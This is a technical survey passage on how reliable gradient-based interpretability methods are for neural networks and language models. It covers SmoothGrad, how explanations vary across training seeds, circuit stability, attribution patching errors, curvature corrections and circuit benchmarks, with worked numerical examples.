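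This theory covers ReLU networks before training and does not include softmax attention. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease as a network trains. Transformers combine residual connections with normalisation, which resembles the arrangement in which gradient correlations decay slowly. Many also use smooth activation functions, whose slope changes continuously.

A brief search found no direct measurement of how fast gradients in a trained Transformer lose correlation as inputs move apart. The claim that these gradients are shattered seems to rest on citation. For example, *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues, 2026) describes raw gradients of deep networks as locally shattered and cites the 2017 result.

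### The gradient of a blurred function

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the best-known remedy for rough gradients. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes the gradient for each noised copy, and averages the results:

$$G(x) = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla f(x+\varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

With many samples, this approaches the expected value of $\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)$. Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so the result is also the gradient of $\tilde f(x) = \mathbb E[f(x+\varepsilon)]$, which is $f$ blurred with noise of width $\sigma$.

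For the ripple, the average can be worked out exactly. Expanding the cosine gives

$$\mathbb E[\cos(1000x + 1000\varepsilon)] = \cos(1000x)\,\mathbb E[\cos(1000\varepsilon)] = e^{-(1000\sigma)^2/2}\cos(1000x),$$

because the sine term averages to zero by symmetry. The straight line keeps its slope of 1 and only the ripple shrinks:

| Noise width $\sigma$ | Amplitude of the ripple's gradient | Smoothed gradient at $x = 1$ |
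|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.62 |
| 0.001 | 6.07 | 4.41 |
| 0.002 | 1.35 | 1.76 |
| 0.003 | 0.11 | 1.06 |

These values assume infinitely many samples. At $\sigma = 0.002$, single gradients at $x = 1$ have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average over 50 of them has a standard error of about 1, as large as the slope being estimated. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 5,000 samples. For this function, setting $x$ to zero and running the model once would take far less computation.

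Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, compared how many samples must be averaged for gradients and for layer-wise relevance propagation. The error falls as $1/\sqrt m$ for both, so halving it takes four times as many samples. For gradients, the constant in the error bound grows with the size of the model's weights, but for LRP-β, a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately, the bound does not depend on the weights. The guarantee is strong only at $\beta = 0$, where all scores lie between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$, the bound on the range of scores for a 12-layer network is over 12 million, and the required number of samples grows with the square of the range. The analysis covers ordinary layers and activation functions, not attention.

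Smoothing also does little about saturation unless the noise is very wide. For the earlier example $\min(1, x_1+x_2)$ at $(1,1)$, a noisy copy has a non-zero gradient only if the noise pushes the sum below 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$ this happens about twice in 10,000 samples, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.0002. With $\sigma = 1$ the gradient rises to 0.24, but the noise is then as large as the inputs.

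### What smoothing costs

A smoothed gradient describes a blurred version of the model's function rather than the model itself. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the explanation gap and defines it as the squared distance between the model's gradient and the gradient of the surrogate function that a method in effect explains, summed over the data. A plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

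In the ripple example with $\sigma = 0.002$, the two functions never differ by more than 0.009, but their gradients differ by up to 8.6. This gap is large even though smoothing brings the gradient much closer to the effect of removing $x$, which suggests that the gap reflects a loss of information about local sensitivity. It does not show whether the smoothed score predicts large changes less well or is a worse guide to what the model relies on.

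For most methods nobody has the surrogate function in hand, so Mehrpanah and colleagues use a substitute. They compute the average spatial frequency of an explanation, which is high for a grainy map and low for a smooth one, and record how much a method changes it relative to the plain gradient. The figures below are averages over 1,000 images:

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM |
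|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Convolutional, smooth activation | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.133 |
| ViT-B16, a vision Transformer | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.181 |

Grad-CAM, which computes a coarse map from a late layer of the network, changed the frequency most in the two pretrained networks at the bottom of the table. The first two rows show another way to avoid the trade-off. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained the same small network with a rounded-off version of ReLU, which nearly halved the graininess of its plain gradient and left SmoothGrad with little to remove. The explanation then describes the actual model, but this approach requires training a smoother model, so it doesn't help with one that already exists.

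The bottom row is the closest available evidence on a trained Transformer, but it is hard to interpret. SmoothGrad would leave the frequency unchanged if the gradients for all noised copies of an image were either nearly the same or completely unrelated. Unrelated gradients would have this effect because an average of unrelated grainy maps is also grainy, and the measure ignores the overall size of the scores. Distinguishing the two cases would require correlating the gradients of the noised copies with each other.

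Mehrpanah and colleagues' measure doesn't change when an explanation map shifts sideways, which they count as an advantage, but for some models this hides the main effect of noise. Essafouri and colleagues explained a neural weather model, in one case by asking which high-altitude winds mattered for the rain forecast around Paris. When they added noise to the wind field, the forecast changed by only about 1 per cent, but the high scores moved to other places on the map. SmoothGrad averages the maps from noisy inputs point by point. If one map peaks at position 3 and another at position 5, their average has two half-height peaks and no indication that they belong together.

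Their alternative, WassersteinGrad, turns each map into a distribution of positive scores that sum to one. It then looks for the distribution that can be turned into each of the others with the least total movement of score. In this example, that distribution has a single peak near position 4. They report consistent improvements over the gradient-based methods they compared it with. The method discards the sign of every score. It also needs inputs where a position between two others is meaningful, which is true of a weather map but not of text such as "Mary and John", where the token halfway between the names is "and".

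For Transformers, they suggest that noise can switch attention to other positions, which would redirect the gradient too. They support this with an idealised model of tokens as interacting particles, which they present as motivation, not proof. If language models behave the same way, averaging over noised embeddings would mix explanations of several attention patterns.

### Different training runs

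Two models can reach the same accuracy and still get different explanations, even if each gradient is exact. In 2023, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured this by training image classifiers 30 times with different random seeds. They divided the length of the average attribution map by the length of the vector of standard deviations. A signal-to-noise ratio below 1 means that the seeds contributed more to a single map than the part common to all of them. The ranges cover three convolutional networks and two datasets:

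| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.58–0.74 |
| SmoothGrad on top of integrated gradients | 0.47–0.88 |
| LIME | 0.61–1.00 |
| SHAP | 0.25–0.42 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 0.82–3.17 |

If the deviations of different networks are independent, the ratios for plain gradients imply a cosine similarity of only about 0.15 to 0.25 between two networks' maps. LIME and SHAP, which estimate scores from the model's outputs for altered inputs, didn't solve the problem, and SHAP had the lowest ratios. Smoothing over nearby inputs helped only a little, as one would expect if the networks had learned different functions. In tests on small networks, wider layers raised the ratio, while more layers and added nonlinearities lowered it. Fixing the initial weights and varying only the rest of the training raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so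 the order of the training data also matters.

Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{30}$, or about 5.5. Whether averaging is appropriate depends on what someone wants to explain. Woerl and colleagues had in mind researchers who train a classifier on medical images to find out which tissue features predict an outcome, so they treat anything that depends on the seed as noise. When auditing a single model, however, the differences between networks may be real, because two networks can rely on different features of the same image. Averaging over retrained copies would then hide what the audited model does.

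Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, ran a similar experiment on language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, or its French counterpart CamemBERT for French texts, 200 times, changing only the random seed. They then selected models of equal accuracy and explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, so their results do not directly measure the stability of plain gradients. Their stability score is the average correlation between one model's explanation and the mean of the other models' explanations.

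In the simplest task, models had to tell whether a ten-word sentence contained "John" or "James". Stability was close to perfect, and nearly all the relevance went to the name. A second version of the task replaced "James" with a random word, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. For this class stability fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every sentence correctly. No word in such a sentence is evidence for the class, but the method still distributes its score over the words present.

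A correlation of 0.7 with the mean of the other models overstates how closely two individual models agree, because averaging removes the other models' individual deviations. If every explanation is a shared part plus independent noise, it corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between two models. Explanations were also more stable for sorting abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics than for sorting French press articles into news and opinion, perhaps because the abstracts contain more words that indicate their category. All the models for a task started from the same pretrained weights, so the experiment leaves out any variation that pretraining would add.

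Some errors in gradient-based explanations are the same for every seed, so averaging over seeds does not remove them. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) counts how often each token position received the highest score over thousands of examples. The pattern differed between seeds but was more regular than random scores would be, and in most settings plain gradients favoured particular positions more than other methods did.

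### Too few prompts

A circuit for a task such as choosing between two names usually comes from scores averaged over many prompts, so it depends on the choice of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) studied this dependence for edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to the connections between components, and for EAP-IG, which combines EAP with integrated gradients.

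They first measured the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small by patching each one. The standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it was often larger than the mean. The exact effects vary because a connection can matter more on one prompt than on another, and the gradient estimate adds error to that variation.

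Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the standard deviation of a score to a tenth, which would leave an uncertainty of about 5 per cent for the exact effects and 10 per cent or more for EAP. Even these small errors can change a circuit, because it keeps only the connections with the highest scores, and those near the cut-off can drop in or out. To measure this, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original dataset 100 times, with replacement, and repeated the whole procedure on each new dataset. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56, which for two circuits of 100 connections each means about 72 in common.

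Completely new datasets gave a higher average, 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. This order is surprising because new prompts also bring sampling error. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust than the individual connections. However, the averages are not fully comparable, because they combine several models and tasks, and one of the three tasks had no paraphrased version.

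The choice of method mattered even more. On Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, they ran seven variants of the procedure for a task in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20 per cent of inputs, but one of those six had a Jaccard index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. Very different circuits can thus match the model about equally well. For the task of choosing between two names, the circuits had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69 per cent of inputs. Because none of these circuits matched the model well, their instability is weak evidence about circuits that do.

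Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average index exceeds 0.8. This resampling detects only random error. If the gradient misjudges a connection in the same way on every prompt, for example because effects of opposite sign cancel, the score will be stable across resamples but still wrong.

A better estimate can reduce the variation. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change in the activation on that step and add up the results, which gives the conductance. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where its gradient is 2, and then stays constant while its gradient is 0. The average gradient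 is 1, so EAP-IG gives a score of $1 \times 1 = 1$. Conductance gives $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2$, which is what the activation contributed. On four models and three tasks, circuits found with conductance from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and they reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

More prompts do not help if the model handles them in different ways. Wu and colleagues also found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test whether GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject. The circuits fell into two groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no connections. Averaging over both templates would produce a mixture that may describe neither. This doesn't contradict the index of 0.80 for paraphrases, which compares circuits averaged over whole datasets and excludes the verb task.

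### Averaging the context away on purpose

A recent method uses an average over prompts to remove whatever is specific to one of them. The Jacobian lens, introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, starts from the Jacobian, the matrix of gradients of every number in the final residual stream with respect to every number in an earlier layer $\ell$. It averages this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over all positions $t$ in them, and over all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

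$$J_\ell = \mathbb E_{t,\,t'\ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the matrix that produces the logits gives a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word in the vocabulary corresponds to one direction in the layer. The "J-space" is the set of activations formed by adding a few of these directions with positive weights, so it depends directly on averaged Jacobians.

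The researchers average the Jacobian over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words, which they want to isolate, with how the model uses that concept in that context. In the ripple example, averaging the derivative over all $x$ likewise leaves the slope of 1 and discards the ripple. However, a direction that raises a word's logit on half the prompts and lowers it on the other half can average to zero, even though it matters on every prompt.

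They checked the directions by intervening on them. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning. Their qualitative results held when they varied the number of prompts or kept the attention patterns fixed while computing the gradients. But in roughly the first third of the layers, the word lists were still noisy and mostly impossible to interpret after averaging.

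## Gradient estimates of component importance against activation patching

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate what activation patching measures exactly, so researchers can check its scores one component at a time. For a typical attention head, the estimate is off by about 4 to 7 per cent. Errors are often much larger for the heads that matter most, for MLP neurons patched before their activation function, and for the residual stream. Second derivatives, modified backward rules or a few real patches can remove much of the error. But more accurate scores for single components do not always produce a better circuit, because a circuit depends on what its components do together.

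### The error as curvature

Let $\delta = n(x') - n(x)$ be the change that a patch makes to a component's activation. Taylor's formula splits the true effect into three parts:

$$I(n) = \delta^{\top}\nabla f + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \text{remainder}.$$

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. The second term contains $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, so it measures how quickly the gradient changes as the patch begins. The remainder grows with the cube of the patch size if $H$ changes smoothly between the original and patched activations.

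Patching the input of the sigmoid $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ from 4 to 0 lowers its output from 0.982 to 0.5, so the true effect is −0.482. The slope at 4 is 0.0177, which gives a first-order estimate of $-4 \times 0.0177 = -0.071$. The second derivative at 4 is −0.0170, so the curvature term adds $\tfrac12 \times 16 \times (-0.0170) = -0.136$. The total of −0.207 is still less than half of the true effect, because both derivatives are taken at 4 and the sigmoid is much steeper near 0.

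Splitting the patch into steps and computing both derivatives afresh at the start of each one works much better. From 4 to 2 the estimated change is −0.069, and from 2 to 0 it is −0.370:

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point | −0.071 |
| Gradient and curvature, one step | −0.207 |
| Gradient and curvature, two steps | −0.439 |
| Gradient and curvature, four steps | −0.479 |
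| Gradient at the midpoint | −0.420 |
| True effect | −0.482 |

The gradient at the midpoint, where $x = 2$, gives the exact effect of a patch for any quadratic function, so it includes the curvature term without computing a second derivative. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) uses the midpoint gradient in its theory of how the effects of patching different parts of an internal state add up. However, this gradient requires running the model with the component halfway between its two values, whereas ordinary attribution patching takes every gradient from one unaltered run.

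Curvature at the starting point can also mislead. Patching the same sigmoid in the opposite direction, from 0 to 4, raises the output by 0.482, but the gradient estimate is 1.000. The second derivative at 0 is zero, so the second-order correction leaves this estimate unchanged. The midpoint gradient gives 0.420 here too. If the patch goes from 4 to −16, the true effect is −0.982 and the first-order estimate is −0.353. The second-order estimate is −3.76, because the fitted parabola keeps falling while the sigmoid levels off at zero.

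### Curvature corrections on language models

Luyang Zhang and Jialu Wang tested these corrections in *When Attribution Patching Lies* on models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were choosing between two names, naming a later year, and completing factual sentences. For the name task, they swapped names between the two prompts. For the other two tasks, they replaced the third token with a random one. Their main measure is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

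The error of plain attribution patching on this measure ran from 7 per cent, for Gemma-2-2B on the later-year task, to 69 per cent, for Pythia-410M on facts. The table shows part of their results, with integrated gradients (IG) computed separately for each head:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One curvature correction | Five steps | IG, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
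| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, later year | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

On the name task, five steps removed more than 80% of the error for both GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In the last row, a single correction more than doubled the error, as it did for the sigmoid patched to −16. Zhang and Wang attribute this to unusually large patches, which a parabola fitted at the starting point no longer describes well.

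The factual tasks hardly improved, and curvature alone probably cannot explain why. For a single component, both IG and the stepwise correction converge to the exact effect of the patch as the number of steps grows. Yet on facts the two methods had almost the same large error. On the name task for Pythia-410M, increasing the IG steps from 10 to 35 raised the error slightly, to 18.5 per cent. Either the output has very sharp bends that even 35 steps miss, or the estimates and the real patches differed in some detail, such as the positions they covered or the numerical precision. In the second case, the large errors on facts would be weak evidence about the reliability of gradients.

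Across all heads, including the many with small effects, attribution patching was much more accurate. Zhang and Wang found median errors of 4.1 per cent for Pythia-410M, 5.1 for GPT-2 small, 5.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.4 for Gemma-2-2B, and one curvature correction reduced these to between 0.5 and 1.3 per cent. In Gemma-2-2B, the uncorrected error rose from 7.4 to 16.1 per cent when the replacement activations came from another prompt, and to 18.3 per cent when the replacement was zero. The estimate is also very accurate for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, where its correlation with the real effects at two layers of GPT-2 small was at least 0.9996 before any correction. Patching one latent usually changes the activation only slightly, and a linear approximation works best for small changes.

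Even a few bad estimates can change which heads look important. In GPT-2 small, head 11 of layer 4 had the seventh-largest true effect on the name task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect at 0.174, which ranked the head 27th. The curvature correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. As in the first sigmoid example, the correction has the right sign but removes less than half of the error.

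### What the correction costs

The curvature term requires only the product $H\delta$, which can be computed with a second backward pass through the gradient calculation. How much computation is saved by not forming the full matrix $H$ depends on whether each component needs its own product.

If it does, the correction takes more computation than patching the head directly and is less accurate. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one correction and ten for five steps, while a real patch takes one forward pass and has no error. They also estimate that ten steps of IG for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, but one forward pass per head would measure the effect that IG approximates.

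They also describe a version that takes less computation, in which all components share one product. The shared correction moves the scores from isolated effects towards a division of the joint effect. In the example of $f = x_1x_2$, patched from $(1,1)$ to $(0,0)$, replacing either input alone lowers the output by 1, so the gradient estimate of −1 for each is exact. A separate correction for each input is zero, because $f$ has no curvature in either input alone. A shared product also includes the interaction between the inputs, which adds 0.5 to each estimate. The resulting scores of −0.5 are wrong for the single patches but sum to −1, the effect of replacing both inputs.

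In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues discuss this mixing. To reduce it, they multiply each component's change by +1 or −1 at random, compute the shared product, and average over several draws. Interactions then contribute noise with an average of zero, so the result approaches each component's own curvature.

### A warning sign for bad estimates

The curvature term can serve as a warning even where it is a poor correction. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, for which higher values mean less reliable estimates:

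$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\delta^{\top}\nabla f|}.$$

The score $\tilde R$ divides the curvature term by the gradient estimate. For the sigmoid patched from 4 to 0, it is 1.93, far above the threshold of 0.3. If the patch starts at 10, where the curve is much flatter, the score rises to 5.0. The gradient and the second derivative both shrink at the flat end, so their ratio remains informative. For this patch, however, the corrected estimate is only −0.003, while the true effect is −0.5. Head 11 of layer 4 also had a high score, 1.32.

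The score was tested on 3,600 measurements of heads and neurons in Pythia-410M to see how well it detected estimates that were off by more than 50 per cent. With a threshold of 0.3, it flagged 40 per cent of all components and 89 per cent of those with bad estimates (the recall), but only 36 per cent of the flagged components had bad estimates (the precision). Out of 100 components, about 16 have bad estimates. The score flags 14 of those, misses 2, and wrongly flags 26 others.

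The score is useful for deciding where to run real patches, since a false alarm adds one forward pass. But the estimates it doesn't flag may still be wrong. In the sigmoid patched from 0 to 4, the score is zero although the estimate is twice the true effect. The score is more reliable for components with larger effects. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, the chance that a bad estimate scored higher than a good one was above 97 per cent on every model, compared with 70 per cent in the test on Pythia-410M.

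### Local or downstream curvature

Kramár and colleagues traced many of attribution patching's worst misses to saturated attention, a nonlinearity right next to the patched query or key. Zhang and Wang argue that the dominant error comes from the network's response further downstream, so fixes for local nonlinearities are incomplete. The two claims conflict less than they seem to, and Zhang and Wang state theirs more strongly than their evidence supports.

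For an MLP neuron with input $z$ and activation $h = g(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2 f}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\,g''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial h^2}\,g'(z)^2.$$

The first term contains the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the second contains the curvature of everything after it. Zhang and Wang compared the full second derivative with $g''(z)$ alone. The full derivative was 2 to 66 times larger, the correlation between the two was 0.04, and a correction based on $g''(z)$ produced errors above 750 per cent. But $g''(z)$ omits the factor $\partial f/\partial h$, which varies in size and sign from neuron to neuron, so the two would differ even if all the curvature came from the activation function.

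Measurements on two Pythia models suggest that, for neurons, most of the error in gradient estimates of patching effects comes from the activation function. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 per cent for patches applied before the activation function and 4.3 per cent for patches applied after it, although the rest of the network was the same. In Pythia-2.8B, it fell from 35.4 to 6.2 per cent. These results support the recommendation by Kramár and colleagues to measure neurons after their activation function.

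Attention heads are different because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which enters the residual stream through a linear map. Any curvature must therefore come from later layers, including the softmax in later heads. For instance, if an S-inhibition head's output changes the saturated attention of a name mover head, the error arises downstream of the patched head but is still a case of softmax saturation. Zhang and Wang did not report results for queries and keys, the components for which Kramár and colleagues found the saturation problem.

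The query-key fix is exact for the softmax that directly follows a patch but does not correct for later ones. A curvature correction covers every later layer, but it relies on a quadratic approximation, which is poor where a softmax is flat.

### Learning the error from a few real patches

Guided-AP, the method in the follow-up by Zhang and colleagues, does not require knowing where the error comes from. Each real patch shows how far off the estimate for that component was. If the errors follow a pattern, a few patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components.

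The first version works within one prompt. It sorts the components into eight groups by the size of their estimates, runs real patches on an equal sample from each group, and adds the sample's median error to the estimate for every component it has not patched. It uses the remaining computing time to run real patches on the components with the largest estimates. The competing strategy uses the same total computing time to patch only the components with the largest estimates, without correcting the other estimates.

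On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 real patches among the 14,336 neurons of each tested layer, Guided-AP's average error was lower by 17 per cent on names, 26 per cent on facts and 20 per cent on subject-verb agreement. On Qwen3-32B, it was lower by 14 to 18 per cent. The sample must represent ordinary components. In a control, Zhang and colleagues took the shift from the components with the largest estimates, which raised the average error in eight of nine settings.

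These gains matter less for finding important neurons than one might expect from the percentages. Both strategies found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, since both run real patches on the largest estimates. The improvement is in the many small estimates, which matters for adding them up or comparing whole layers.

The second version uses the errors from earlier prompts to correct a component's average effect over later prompts. On facts, it reduced the error of these averages by 75 to 79 per cent for two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Averaging the effects from the same real patches without the gradient estimates gave 6 to 15 times more error than correcting the estimates. This is good evidence that the gradients carry information even when they are individually inaccurate. Where the correction helped, Zhang and colleagues project that it saves as much computation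 as it uses after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

The same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on the name task. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the component's average error and is less than twice as large. The method measured components on prompts where their estimates were large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical. Zhang and colleagues consider the failure consistent with this selection bias. Choosing prompts at random would reduce the bias but use more patches on components with little effect.

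### Effects that cancel

A component can have a small gradient estimate even when no function between it and the output is flat. It may affect the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimate is $1.00 - 0.99 = 0.01$, a tenth of the true total.

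GradDrop, the second change that Kramár and colleagues made in AtP\*, their improved version of attribution patching, breaks up such cancellations. It repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. For a model with $L$ layers, the score of a component is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_{\ell}(n)\big|,$$

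where $\hat I_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. Dividing by $L-1$ compensates for the pass that blocks the component's own layer and gives it a score of zero.

Suppose the model in the example has 24 layers and the whole indirect effect runs through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and each of the other 22 passes gives 0.01. The score is $(1.00 + 0.22)/23 = 0.053$, about five times the plain estimate. This may rank the component high enough to be tested with a real patch, but the score is no longer an unbiased estimate of the effect, and taking absolute values removes the sign.

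Kramár and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of three neurons that GradDrop had recovered, to check whether cancellation had caused real misses. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between different indirect paths.

The AtP\* paper evaluates a ranking by how many forward passes it takes to find the most important components when running real patches in ranked order. A perfect ranking needs one pass per component. Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, including methods that patch random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it further. GradDrop's extra backward passes add a fixed amount of compute, and the paper's overall compute comparison gives more weight to the top of the list, so the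 query-key fix alone looks better there. GradDrop is worth the extra compute mainly for someone who wants to miss few important components.

Kramár and colleagues also offer a way to check for important components that the ranking missed. After running activation patching on the top-ranked components, one patches random subsets of the rest. If these patches have little effect, a statistical test bounds how large any missed effect is likely to be.

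### Relevance patching

Modified backward rules, which improve token scores in many tests, can also improve attribution patching. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the formula $\delta^\top \nabla f$ but replaces the gradient with the coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. It takes as much computation as attribution patching. The method holds normalisation factors and activation gates constant and, in models with gated MLPs, halves the products. It does not hold attention weights constant, so the ordinary softmax gradient remains.

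They correlated both kinds of estimate with the results of activation patching on 100 prompts of the name task:

| Model | MLP outputs, gradient / RelP | Attention outputs, gradient / RelP | Residual stream, gradient / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 / 0.992 | 0.979 / 0.962 | 0.753 / 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006 / 0.956 | 0.461 / 0.965 | 0.740 / 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 / 0.948 | 0.879 / 0.903 | 0.695 / 0.874 |
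| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 / 0.952 | 0.942 / 0.956 | 0.391 / 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 / 0.622 | 0.395 / 0.569 | 0.230 / 0.549 |

The headline result is for MLP outputs in GPT-2 large, where the correlation rose from almost zero with plain gradients to 0.956 with relevance patching. The gaps were often much smaller elsewhere, especially for attention outputs. Plain gradients did better in one of the 24 comparisons, for attention outputs in GPT-2 small. For Qwen2-7B, relevance patching did better in every comparison but still correlated only moderately with the effects measured by activation patching.

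In the GPT-2 models, the only changes to the plain gradient are holding the normalisation factor and the gate constant, so the improvement must come from those two rules. Nanda had already blamed normalisation for the failures of attribution patching in the residual stream, where patches are large. He had also found poor estimates for GPT-2 small's first MLP, which acts almost like a second embedding layer.

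Estimates that are all double the true values still correlate perfectly with them, but one extreme error can ruin the correlation for a set of otherwise good estimates. The first MLP in GPT-2 small is such a case. A correlation of 0.006 in GPT-2 large therefore does not mean that every gradient estimate was useless. Zhang and Wang measured absolute errors and left relevance patching out of their comparison, so it is unclear how relevance patching compares with a curvature correction.

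Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used the method to find circuits of sparse autoencoder features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. These circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with ten-step integrated gradients, and finding them took a fraction of the computation. With either method, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

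### Accurate single effects and good circuits

Everything so far treats the effect of one patch as the correct answer, but someone looking for a circuit needs to know which set of connections can carry the behaviour when everything else is switched off. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark tests this by keeping the connections that a method ranks highest, replacing the activations on all others with those from a second prompt, and measuring how much of the full model's performance remains. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) averages this over circuits of different sizes, and higher is better.

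Edin and colleagues list the following scores. The average covers eleven combinations of model and task, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B:

| Method | Average | GPT-2, names | Qwen-2.5, names | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.93 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 |
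| Exact patching of each connection | not available | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.02 | 2.47 |

Another EAP variant, *EAP-GP*, moves the integration path away from saturated regions. Zhang and Wang list it among the methods that make circuits more faithful. GIM uses EAP with the softened softmax, halved products and constant normalisation.

For Qwen-2.5, the exact effects of single connections gave worse circuits than the approximate scores of EAP-IG. A small example shows how this can happen. Let twelve connections feed the output

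$$f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2) + 0.05\,(x_3 + \dots + x_{12}),$$

with every $x$ equal to 1, so that the output is 1.5. The first two connections back each other up, and the other ten contribute a little each:

| Connection | Effect of removing it alone | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each of $x_3$ to $x_{12}$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Ranking connections by their exact single effects puts the ten weak ones first, so a circuit of ten connections contains neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ and produces only 0.5, a third of the full output. Integrated gradients ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, and its circuit of ten produces 1.4. Testing a circuit switches off everything outside it at once, which reveals redundancy that removing connections one at a time misses. EAP-IG moves all the activations together along its path, so its scores include such interactions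 between connections.

The same table shows why GIM can lead on this benchmark but estimate single patches poorly. Zhang and Wang found that GIM had a higher error than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 per-head tasks. On names in GPT-2 small, GIM's error was 54.7 per cent, against 18.1 per cent for attribution patching. If the correct answer is the effect of removing $x_1$ alone, the gradient's score of zero is exact and a score of 0.5 is wrong. Edin and colleagues designed GIM to estimate joint effects, so one would expect it to do well on circuits and poorly on single heads.

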